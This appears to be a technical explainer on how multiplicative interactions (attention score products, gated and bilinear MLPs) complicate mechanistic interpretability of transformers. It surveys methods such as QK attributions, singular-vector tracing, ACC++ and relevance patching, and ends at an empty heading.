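# Multiplicative interactions and gating in mechanistic interpretability

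## Products in a transformer and the problem they pose

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying which internal parts contribute to a given behaviour, what each part computes, and how results pass between them. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications and additions, which are easy to decompose. At several points, however, it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Such a product is called a multiplicative interaction, or gating when one factor scales the other up or down.

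In ordinary matrix multiplication, a network multiplies activations (numbers computed from the current input) by trained weights. The weights are the same for every input, so doubling an activation always doubles its contribution to the result. When the network multiplies two activations together, the effect of each depends on the value of the other, which can also change with the input.

### The residual stream, features and circuits

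A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum, one vector per token, is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their own outputs to the residual stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately.

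At any depth, the stream is a sum x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the output of one earlier component or the initial token vector. A later component that takes a linear reading w·x receives w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ, so an analyst can see how much each earlier part contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this additivity. Normalisation complicates the picture slightly, because it rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Analysts commonly ignore that factor or treat it as a constant.

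A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something a person can recognise, such as a topic or grammatical number. A circuit is a small set of connected parts of the model's computation that together produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example, a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the paper's indirect-object task, the model must complete "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases.

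Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) use this signal to steer the name mover heads away from "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

Two kinds of measurement help to find such circuits. Attribution scores one part of the model by how much it contributed to a later part or to the output. In the simplest version, the analyst projects a head's output onto the direction that raises the score of a given word. Activation patching is an experiment that replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and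 inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Ablation is cruder because it overwrites the activation with zero or an average.

### Where a transformer multiplies

An attention head multiplies twice. For a token i that receives information and a token j that might supply it, the head computes a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xⱼ. Their dot product is the attention score, and both of its factors are readings of the residual stream. A softmax function then turns the scores for token i into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. Next the head multiplies each weight by a value vector W_V xⱼ, adds up the results and applies an output matrix W_O:

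output for token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The indirect-object circuit uses both multiplications. The S-inhibition heads write into the queries of the name mover heads, so they act through the product of query and key. The name reaches the output through the product of attention weight and value. An S-inhibition head's contribution to the answer "Mary" therefore depends on what the name movers would copy from each position.

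Whether an MLP layer multiplies activations together depends on its design. The three designs below differ by one operation each. L, R and D are trained matrices, s is a fixed activation function that acts on each entry separately, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector that D acts on, and ℓⱼ and rⱼ are the rows of L and R that belong to neuron j. The formulas leave out bias terms.

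| Layer | Output | Activation of neuron j | Trained matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP | D s(Lx) | s(ℓⱼ·x) | 2 |
| Gated MLP | D(s(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | s(ℓⱼ·x) × (rⱼ·x) | 3 |
| Bilinear layer | D(Lx ⊙ Rx) | (ℓⱼ·x) × (rⱼ·x) | 3 |

In a gated neuron, s(ℓⱼ·x) is the gate and rⱼ·x is the signal. The most common version, SwiGLU, uses the Swish activation function for s. Swish multiplies a number z by its sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It gives about 3.93 for z = 4 and about −0.07 for z = −4. A signal of 5 therefore becomes an activation of nearly 20 when the gate is open (z = 4) and about −0.4 when it is closed (z = −4).

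If the gate is open and the signal is −5, the activation is close to −20. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can therefore add its output direction to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. A neuron with the older activation function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can only add its output direction.

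The bilinear layer omits s, so its output in any chosen direction is a weighted sum of products of two input entries. This sum is a quadratic function xᵀQx, where the symmetric matrix Q is the interaction matrix for that direction.

Mixture-of-experts models add another multiplication. For each token, a small router selects a few MLPs, called experts. The larger model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts block. The router selects four of them, and the model multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight computed from the router's scores. Since the experts are themselves SwiGLU layers, the block's output contains products of a router weight, a gate and a signal.

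### Why circuit analysis prefers sums

Take y = a + b with a = 2 and b = 3. Setting a to zero lowers y by 2, whatever b is, and setting b to zero lowers it by 3. The two effects add up to 5, the full value of y.

For the product y = ab, the same values give y = 6. Setting either factor to zero removes all 6, so the two effects add to 12, twice the output they were supposed to explain. If both factors start at zero, restoring either one alone changes nothing, so the two effects add to 0, although restoring both gives 6.

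The algebra shows where the discrepancy comes from. If a changes by Δa and b by Δb, then

Δ(ab) = b Δa + a Δb + Δa Δb

For the removal of both factors, this gives −6 − 6 + 6 = −6. The last term is an interaction effect, the part of a joint effect that cannot be assigned to either component alone, and a sum has no such term. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) likewise prove that the interaction in activation patching is zero where the effects of a component and of the rest of the model add up downstream.

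Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit to show that two reasonable experiments can give different answers about which components belong to the same circuit. In their example, C is active only if A and B both are. A product behaves this way when zero means "off". If a researcher corrupts one component at a time in a working run, corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both are identified as important. If the researcher instead repairs one component at a time in a corrupted run, repairing A or B alone has no effect, so neither is identified.

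An attribution score for a gate also may not transfer from one input to another. If y = ab and b = 3, raising a by 1 raises y by 3. On another prompt, where b = 30, the same change raises y by 30. The score therefore depends on both the gate and the signal it multiplies.

Products also increase the number of terms an analysis must track. If 100 earlier components have written to the residual stream, a linear reading of it has 100 terms, but the product of two such readings has 10,000, one for each pairing of a term from the first reading with a term from the second.

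### How gated layers spread, and what the 2021 framework left out

Gating is older than the transformer; recurrent networks of the 1990s used gates to control what they stored and forgot. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) simplified the idea into the gated linear unit, in which a sigmoid gate scales a linear signal. They kept the signal linear to help with training. The gradients a network learns from tend to shrink as they pass backwards through its layers, and the linear signal gives them a path on which the activation function does not shrink them. They also tried bilinear layers, which they credit to Mnih and Hinton (2007).

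*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) brought gated layers to transformers, testing several as replacements for the standard MLP. Gated layers have a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. SwiGLU and a close relative, GEGLU, predicted held-out text best. Shazeer offered no explanation for their success, attributing it to "divine benevolence".

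Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since offered a partial explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They analyse two-layer networks in a simplified theory of training and find that the gate makes the optimisation problem better conditioned, so gradient descent converges faster. In their experiments, gating did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. If they are right, developers adopted products because they speed up learning rather than for their effect on how legible a model is.

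Lyu and colleagues note that gated layers, mostly SwiGLU, are the default in modern language models. Gerstner and Schütze found SwiGLU in the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi models they examined, and the GELU-based variant in Google's Gemma. GPT-2 small, where researchers found the indirect-object circuit, has standard MLPs, so methods developed on it do not necessarily work on gated models.

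Elhage and colleagues developed the theory of transformer circuits on models with at most two layers, containing attention but no MLPs. They multiplied out the computation of a one-layer model into a sum of paths from input token to output, with one direct path and one through each head. The attention weights in these paths still depend on the input, so they ran the model once to save its attention patterns, then again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens. Many later studies have used the same technique.

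Elhage and colleagues could also explain some behaviour from the product itself. A single head represents the relation between an earlier token, the current token and the next one as a product of two functions, one of the earlier and current tokens, the other of the earlier and next tokens. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They frequently observed such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, and the multiplicative form explained them.

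They reported "much less success" with MLPs. The standard layers they considered use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and GELU prevents the expansion into paths. About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in MLPs, and many heads interact with them, so the framework could account for less than the remaining third. Wang and colleagues left the same gap because they did not intervene on MLPs in their main experiments. In a preliminary check, knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them destroyed the ability.

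### Two views of what to do about products

One approach is to analyze existing trained models and treat products as breaks in an otherwise additive trace. The analyst can freeze one factor at its value on the current input, or split the credit between the factors, for example with a half rule that gives half to each. The analyst can also replace the layer with one that is easier to follow, such as a transcoder, which is a wide, sparsely active layer trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

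*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) applies freezing to both attention and standard MLPs. It treats each as a selection among stored or computed values and holds the selections fixed, so that scores add up across the whole model. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores ranked components within a layer much as ablation did, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96. On the indirect-object task, the method recovered the link from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers.

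That is good evidence that frozen traces can be useful, but weaker evidence that they capture causes, because components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including those without the task. Chen and colleagues also still had to decide how to divide credit after freezing, and they chose to give the query, key and value branches of each head equal weight.

The opposite view is that the activation function, rather than the product, makes MLPs hard to interpret. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, points out that a ReLU layer also scales its input, by 1 where a neuron's input is positive and by 0 elsewhere, but one has to run the layer to know which neurons get a 1. In a bilinear layer, the scaling factor is itself a linear function of the input, and the whole layer reduces to pairwise interactions that one can write down from the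 weights. Sharkey used this to extend the 2021 path expansion to a one-layer transformer with both attention and a bilinear MLP. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise blame the activation function for the difficulty of tracing computations through MLPs, because it introduces interactions among more than two inputs at a time.

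On this account a product is the simplest nonlinearity, and an analyst can treat it exactly if the model contains no other kind. Most existing models do contain others, such as the Swish in SwiGLU layers and the softmax in attention, so someone has to train a new model or convert an old one before the exact analysis applies throughout. An exact description can also be long. Even with attention frozen and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues had to work with matrices of about 2.5 billion entries for each head of a one-layer model, one entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

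## Attention scores as products of features

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers studying their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku held attention weights constant so that the effects of features would add up. Many of the resulting traces left out the step that decided the answer. In July 2025 the team published a remedy, also tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, that multiplies out each attention score into terms for pairs of features.

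### Frozen attention patterns

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, represent a model's computation on one prompt as an attribution graph. Most nodes are features active on that prompt, and each edge gives the direct effect of one feature on a later feature or on the output. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and later ones. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Only about a hundred features are active on any one token.

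The team froze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021, by treating every attention weight Aᵢⱼ from a run on the prompt as a constant. They also froze the normalisation factors. With both fixed, each edge equals the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges entering a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

Freezing attention patterns separates the task of explaining what a model does given its attention pattern from the task of explaining the pattern itself. Attribution graphs covered only the first task, and Ameisen and colleagues reported that this made the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

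One such prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token directly to the output. This showed where the name came from, but not why the attention heads attended to that token rather than another. Earlier work on two-layer models had already explained such completions through induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and copy it. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their graph might be a step backward from that work.

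The same gap appeared with a multiple-choice question. The prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" came mainly from features on and just after the letter B in the list of options. The hard part of the task was picking the right option, which the model did by attending to one option rather than another. The analysis held the attention pattern fixed, so it took that choice as given.

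### Multiplying out the score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap with algebra. With the query and key matrices combined into one, W = W_Qᵀ W_K, the attention score for a receiving token i and a supplying token j is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

up to a constant factor. The expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either token's vector while the other stays fixed. An analyst who can write both vectors as sums can therefore multiply the sums out term by term.

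A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream supplies the sums. It approximates each vector as a few active features plus a constant, and whatever it fails to reproduce becomes an error term:

xᵢ = Σₘ fₘ dₘ + b + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σₙ gₙ dₙ + b + eⱼ

Here fₘ and gₙ are the activations of the features on the two tokens, dₘ and dₙ are the features' directions, b is the autoencoder's bias, and eᵢ and eⱼ are the errors. Substituting both sums into the score gives

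xᵢᵀ W xⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (dₘᵀ W dₙ) + Σₘ fₘ (dₘᵀ W b) + Σₙ gₙ (bᵀ W dₙ) + bᵀ W b + all terms containing eᵢ or eⱼ

The terms of most interest are in the double sum. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which derives the same expansion without the error terms, calls the bracketed factor for each pair of features the pair's attention potential. This factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The prompt determines which features are active and how strongly.

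Kamath and colleagues call the individual terms QK attributions, after "query" and "key", and list them in order of size. The list can be long, because every active feature on one token pairs with every active feature on the other.

An invented example shows what the terms mean. Suppose a model reads "The dog dropped the ball and barked", and one of its attention heads compares "barked" (the query side) with "dog" (the key side). Each token has two active features, and there are no biases or errors. Each cell is the product of a query feature's activation, a key feature's activation and an invented potential.

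| | "animal" on "dog", activation 2 | "noun" on "dog", activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "animal sound" on "barked", activation 2 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1 |
| "verb" on "barked", activation 1 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

The score is 4 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, and most of it comes from the match between an animal sound and an animal. Removing "animal sound" lowers the score by 3, and removing "animal" lowers it by 5. Removing both lowers it by 4 rather than 8, because both of the separate drops include the 4 from the first cell.

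QK attributions avoid this double counting by giving credit to pairs of features. The 4 belongs to "animal sound" and "animal" jointly, so it doesn't have to be divided between them. An analyst who wants one number per feature still has to decide how to divide the credit. The row totals are 3 and 2, and the column totals are 5 and 0. Each set adds up to the full score of 5, so adding all four totals would count the score twice.

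### Head loadings and the return of the MLP

A model has many heads, and a list of feature pairs is of use only for heads that carried something relevant. Kamath and colleagues therefore measure how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. For a source feature n on token j and a target feature m on token i in the next layer, the contribution of one head, its head loading, is

fₘ gₙ (dₘᵀ W_O W_V dₙ) Aᵢⱼ

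In this formula, the attention weight Aᵢⱼ is a recorded number, as it was in the first attribution graphs. The method therefore analyzes attention's two products separately. It first holds the weight fixed to find what a head moved, then expands the score behind that weight to find why the head moved it.

This calculation takes too much compute on transcoder graphs. Their edges can span many layers, and information can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model with 12 heads per layer has 13 options at each layer and about 370,000 routes across five layers, even before counting the tokens a route might visit.

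The remedy is to place features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that each travel along their own mixture of the heads' attention patterns;
- autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, used alongside transcoders for the MLPs;
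- autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer.

The first two accumulated errors from layer to layer until error terms dominated the attributions, so the team chose the third.

That choice let Kamath and colleagues analyze the nonlinearity in attention, but it meant giving up their linear account of the nonlinearity in the MLPs. A transcoder provides a linear path around the MLP it replaces, whereas a pair of autoencoders on either side of an MLP leaves the MLP in place. The researchers therefore have to use gradients, the local slopes of the MLP at the current input, to compute an edge. They acknowledge that the resulting number may hold only for that prompt or may not be interpretable at all.

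### Aunt Sally, World War II and the banana

For "Aunt Sally", the head loadings pointed to a small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. QK attributions suggested that these heads used two overlapping heuristics, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had set this up by moving information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". The attention scores of this earlier group came mostly from "first name" features on "Sally" and features on "Aunt" for a title that precedes a name.

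To test the account, the researchers steered the model by weakening the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" while it was running. They did this only in the input to the query-key product, so the heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that the features affect the answer through the attention score. However, the intervention had to cover many heads, roughly 3–10% of those in the model. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They attribute this difference to backup heads that begin to attend when others stop.

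Two of the interactions could be seen separately with a longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue". When the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on "Sue", which is the classic induction rule. Aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides also interacted, independently of the first pair. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak. One head can therefore add the results of several separate tests into a single score.

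On the World War II question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Part of the score came from the bias on the query side, so these heads favoured correct answers in any context. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was expected strengthened this preference. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and injected it into A or C, and report that these experiments validated the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

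The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a difficulty for this account. A language model reads from left to right, so if the question comes after the options, an option's tokens cannot yet mark it as correct. The post examines three combinations of Llama model and question type that reached at least 90% accuracy with the question either before or after the options, and lists the heads that contributed most directly to the right answer. The lists were nearly identical for both orders, and the top heads ranked the same.

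The post concerns models other than Anthropic's, and it notes that a list of heads gives an incomplete picture, since the same head could read a "correct answer" feature in one case and something else in the other. Anthropic's later work makes that plausible. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., May 2026) returned to the answer-selection head with a tool that displays a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text. None of the examples on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also took part in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, with different features each time. In each case, it matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where such content was due. "Correct answer" was one such mark, so the original explanation was right for its prompt but too narrow as a description of the head.

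The banana example is the best argument for expanding the attention score. Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Rather similar features on "banana" contributed to the answer in both prompts. These features activated a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow prompt and a feature for discordant statements in the red prompt.

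The difference lay in which heads carried the information. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two agreed, and discordance heads did so when they disagreed. The product of the "yellow" and "banana" features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the product of "red" and "banana" did the opposite. A graph with frozen attention would show similar banana features leading to opposite conclusions, but not why.

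In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. Even at moderate steering strengths, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it.

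The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Here too the researchers saw no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum. A feature on "23" for numbers at intervals of five interacted with the feature for the second number, and the signs of the terms followed the same pattern as in the banana example. The mechanism is unlikely to be specific to one phrase, since it works for both fruit and arithmetic, but two prompts do not establish how general it is.

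### Fewer terms through low-rank channels

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and they produce a long list of pairs for each score. Several methods get a shorter list from the query-key matrix itself. In GPT-2 small, W has 768 rows and 768 columns but a rank of at most 64, because each head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, writes such a matrix as a sum of at most 64 simple pieces, so that

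xᵢᵀ W xⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each piece multiplies the query token's component along uₖ by the key token's component along vₖ, then scales the product by σₖ. The pieces can be thought of as communication channels. An earlier head influences this one by writing along uₖ on the query token or along vₖ on the key token. There are no cross terms between channels, so a score has at most 64 terms rather than thousands.

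In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) applied this to GPT-2 small on 256 prompts of the indirect-object task. They discarded the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and kept the rest. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Tracing those channels back to the heads that wrote into them recovered parts of the known circuit from a single run of the model, without patching. The noise rule keeps only positive terms, so a channel that reduces attention to a token cannot appear in the trace.

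*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced the successor method, ACC++, which treats each combination of an earlier component and a channel as a separate candidate. It estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight after the softmax, then removes the most influential ones until the weight falls below a threshold. A candidate therefore counts only if it raises a token's score relative to those of competing tokens. On the indirect-object task, ACC++ cut the average circuit from 7,086 edges to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small.

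Singular directions are computed from the weights alone, so they may not match concepts a person would recognise. Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe each signal from the contexts where it was strongest, then tested whether a judge model could use the description to tell such contexts from random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test does not measure how complete a description is. The largest of the three models had the lowest figure, which suggests that signals may also be less interpretable in models like Claude.

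An analyst can also start with a concept and look for the directions through which it affects attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) average the products of query and key entries over token pairs that match in some respect, then subtract the same average over pairs that do not match. The difference is the part of the interaction due to the match, and singular value decomposition gives its directions. In heads of Llama 3.1 8B that pick out list items of a requested kind, each of five categories, including fruits and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other.

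Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and then ask where one of them is. Two or three dimensions typically encoded the object's position in the list, and nine or ten encoded its identity. Swapping both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention to another box. The researchers could then split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. The remainder is useful for checking how much of the score the known features miss, but the method finds only features that researchers already thought to look for.

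| Method | What one term describes | What the analyst must supply | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | A query feature paired with a key feature | Autoencoders for every layer | Score before softmax |
| Singular-vector tracing (2024) | One channel of the query-key matrix | Nothing beyond the model and a prompt | Score before softmax |
| ACC++ | One earlier component writing into one channel | A threshold for the attention weight | Attention weight after softmax |
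| Contrastive covariance | The subspace for one chosen concept | Matching and non-matching examples | Score before softmax |

The expansions into features and into channels are both exact if they include the errors, but they divide the same score into different terms. A correct sum therefore doesn't prove that a particular list of terms reflects the model's mechanism. Evidence for that has to come from the steering and swapping experiments.

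### From scores to attention patterns

Most of these methods explain individual scores, but a head's output depends on attention weights, which the softmax computes from all the scores for a token. In the invented example, "ball" has the "noun" feature but not "animal", so its score is −1 + 1 = 0. If the softmax covers only the two nouns, "dog" receives over 99% of the attention. If "ball" is replaced with "cat", which is both a noun and an animal, each word gets half, even though the list of terms for "dog" has not changed.

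The "verb" and "noun" term in that example adds 1 to the score of every noun, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A large QK attribution can be irrelevant for the same reason. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their component-level method, which scores an earlier component by how much its contribution varies across positions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Kamath and colleagues could compute all the terms for every position, including the negative terms, but had no automatic way to find the inhibitory terms that mattered, so somebody had to inspect the lists.

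One of the heads in *HeadVis* had attention patterns that linked places and people in ways that made little sense at first. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 test sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, though one did not. In 98% of cases, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's query for a country pointed away from its keys for that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for other cities. The head was suppressing attention to members of the same set. The controlled sentences revealed this rule, but the head's behaviour on ordinary text only partly fitted it.

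Many models use rotary position encoding, which complicates the analysis further by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The matrix between two tokens then changes with the distance between them, so a pair of features that attracts attention across three tokens may not do so across thirty. Kamath and colleagues developed their method for attention without this rotation and did not resolve the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" circuit. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the token vectors instead, so they only need to decompose a single matrix per head.

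The autoencoder's errors also enter the product. Each token's vector is the sum of features, a bias and an error, so the product of two vectors has nine kinds of term, five of which contain an error. Even modest errors can therefore leave a substantial part of a score unlabeled.

Lists for single prompts can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens the model splits a year into, such as "1" and "776". Its QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, as one would expect if the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year, they found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed.

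Heads may be the wrong unit. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to a single head in *Progress on Attention*, an earlier set of preliminary results from Anthropic. The transcoder then usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that attention behaviours are spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the whole attention layer with a larger set of sparsely active units called Lorsa, each meant to capture one behaviour. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides attribution graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that list the main query and key features for each attention unit, so researchers outside Anthropic can now trace attention this way.

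*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model rather than the analysis, using further training to remove most attention connections. After this training, covering 90% of the attribution behind an average graph edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. This leaves fewer attention scores to explain, but each remaining score is still a product of features.

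Luger and colleagues doubt that better units will always yield short explanations. Each Lorsa unit writes to a single output direction, so a behaviour such as induction, which can copy almost any content, is split across many units. The units' query-key products also remain high-rank. The answer-selection head may carry out a single coherent behaviour that needs many dimensions, but the team does not yet have a description of that behaviour precise enough to test.

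## Dividing credit between a gate and the signal it scales

Expanding an attention score assigns credit to pairs of features without dividing it within a pair. In many circuit studies, however, analysts need a score for each component so that they can rank components and keep the highest. If a component acts through a gated MLP, its score depends on how the analyst divides credit for a neuron's activation between the gate and the signal. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) divides it equally. Its method, relevance patching, combines attribution patching (a fast approximation to activation patching) with layer-wise relevance propagation (an older technique for explaining image classifiers).

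### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component it tests, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from three passes. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, saving the activations, and then makes one backward pass. This gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes with each activation. The estimated effect of patching a component is

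(activation on the second prompt − activation on the original prompt) · gradient

Suppose an activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the second, and the output measure rises by 0.4 per unit. The estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The estimate would be exact if the output depended linearly on the activation, but in a real model the slope can change between the two values. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that the estimate is known to be less reliable in the residual stream, where activations are large and normalisation distorts the linear approximation, and in the first MLP of GPT-2 small.

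### Passing a fixed total backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation shows how much each pixel contributed to the score an image received, whereas a gradient shows which pixels would change the score if altered. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a classifier that recognises a scooter in a photograph. The gradient can highlight pixels of empty street, because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the score.

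The method treats the output score as a fixed total of credit, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. In the basic rule for a linear layer, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron with relevance 10 whose inputs contributed 3 and 2 passes back 6 and 4. The total stays the same at every layer, apart from any share that goes to bias terms. This property is called conservation.

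For linear layers, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Other operations need their own rules, most of which treat part of the operation as a constant. For normalisation, the analyst holds the divisor fixed. For Swish, the analyst holds the sigmoid factor fixed, which turns the function into multiplication by a known number.

RelP applies these rules during the backward pass and replaces the gradient in the attribution-patching formula with the resulting coefficient. The model's outputs do not change, and the method still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

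### Why a product receives double credit

For y = ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, and multiplying it by a gives ab. The gradient with respect to b is a, and multiplying it by b also gives ab. Each factor receives credit for the whole product, so the credits sum to 2ab.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an attention score. An input of 3 is multiplied by a weight of 4 to give a query of 12, and by a weight of 5 to give a key of 15, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the score by 180, but the gradient estimate of this drop is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360.

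The same thing happens in a gated MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a SwiGLU layer with its sigmoids frozen is homogeneous of degree two, so doubling the input multiplies the output by four. By Euler's theorem for such functions, multiplying each input by its gradient and summing the products gives exactly twice the output.

The credit doubles each time a path goes through a gated MLP but stays the same along the residual stream. A path through ten gated MLPs would therefore be counted 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. Doubling every score equally would not change the ranking of components, but this uneven doubling would favour those whose influence passes through many MLPs.

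The half rule follows from two requirements. The credits for a and b must add up to ab, and each factor must receive the same amount, so each receives ab/2. In software, the analyst replaces the product y with

½y + ½[y]

where the brackets mark a copy that the backward pass treats as a constant. The value is still y, but the gradient is halved. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that this reproduces the equal split. The rule remains in use: *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) applies it both to gated MLPs and to the product of attention weights and values.

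### One SwiGLU neuron, step by step

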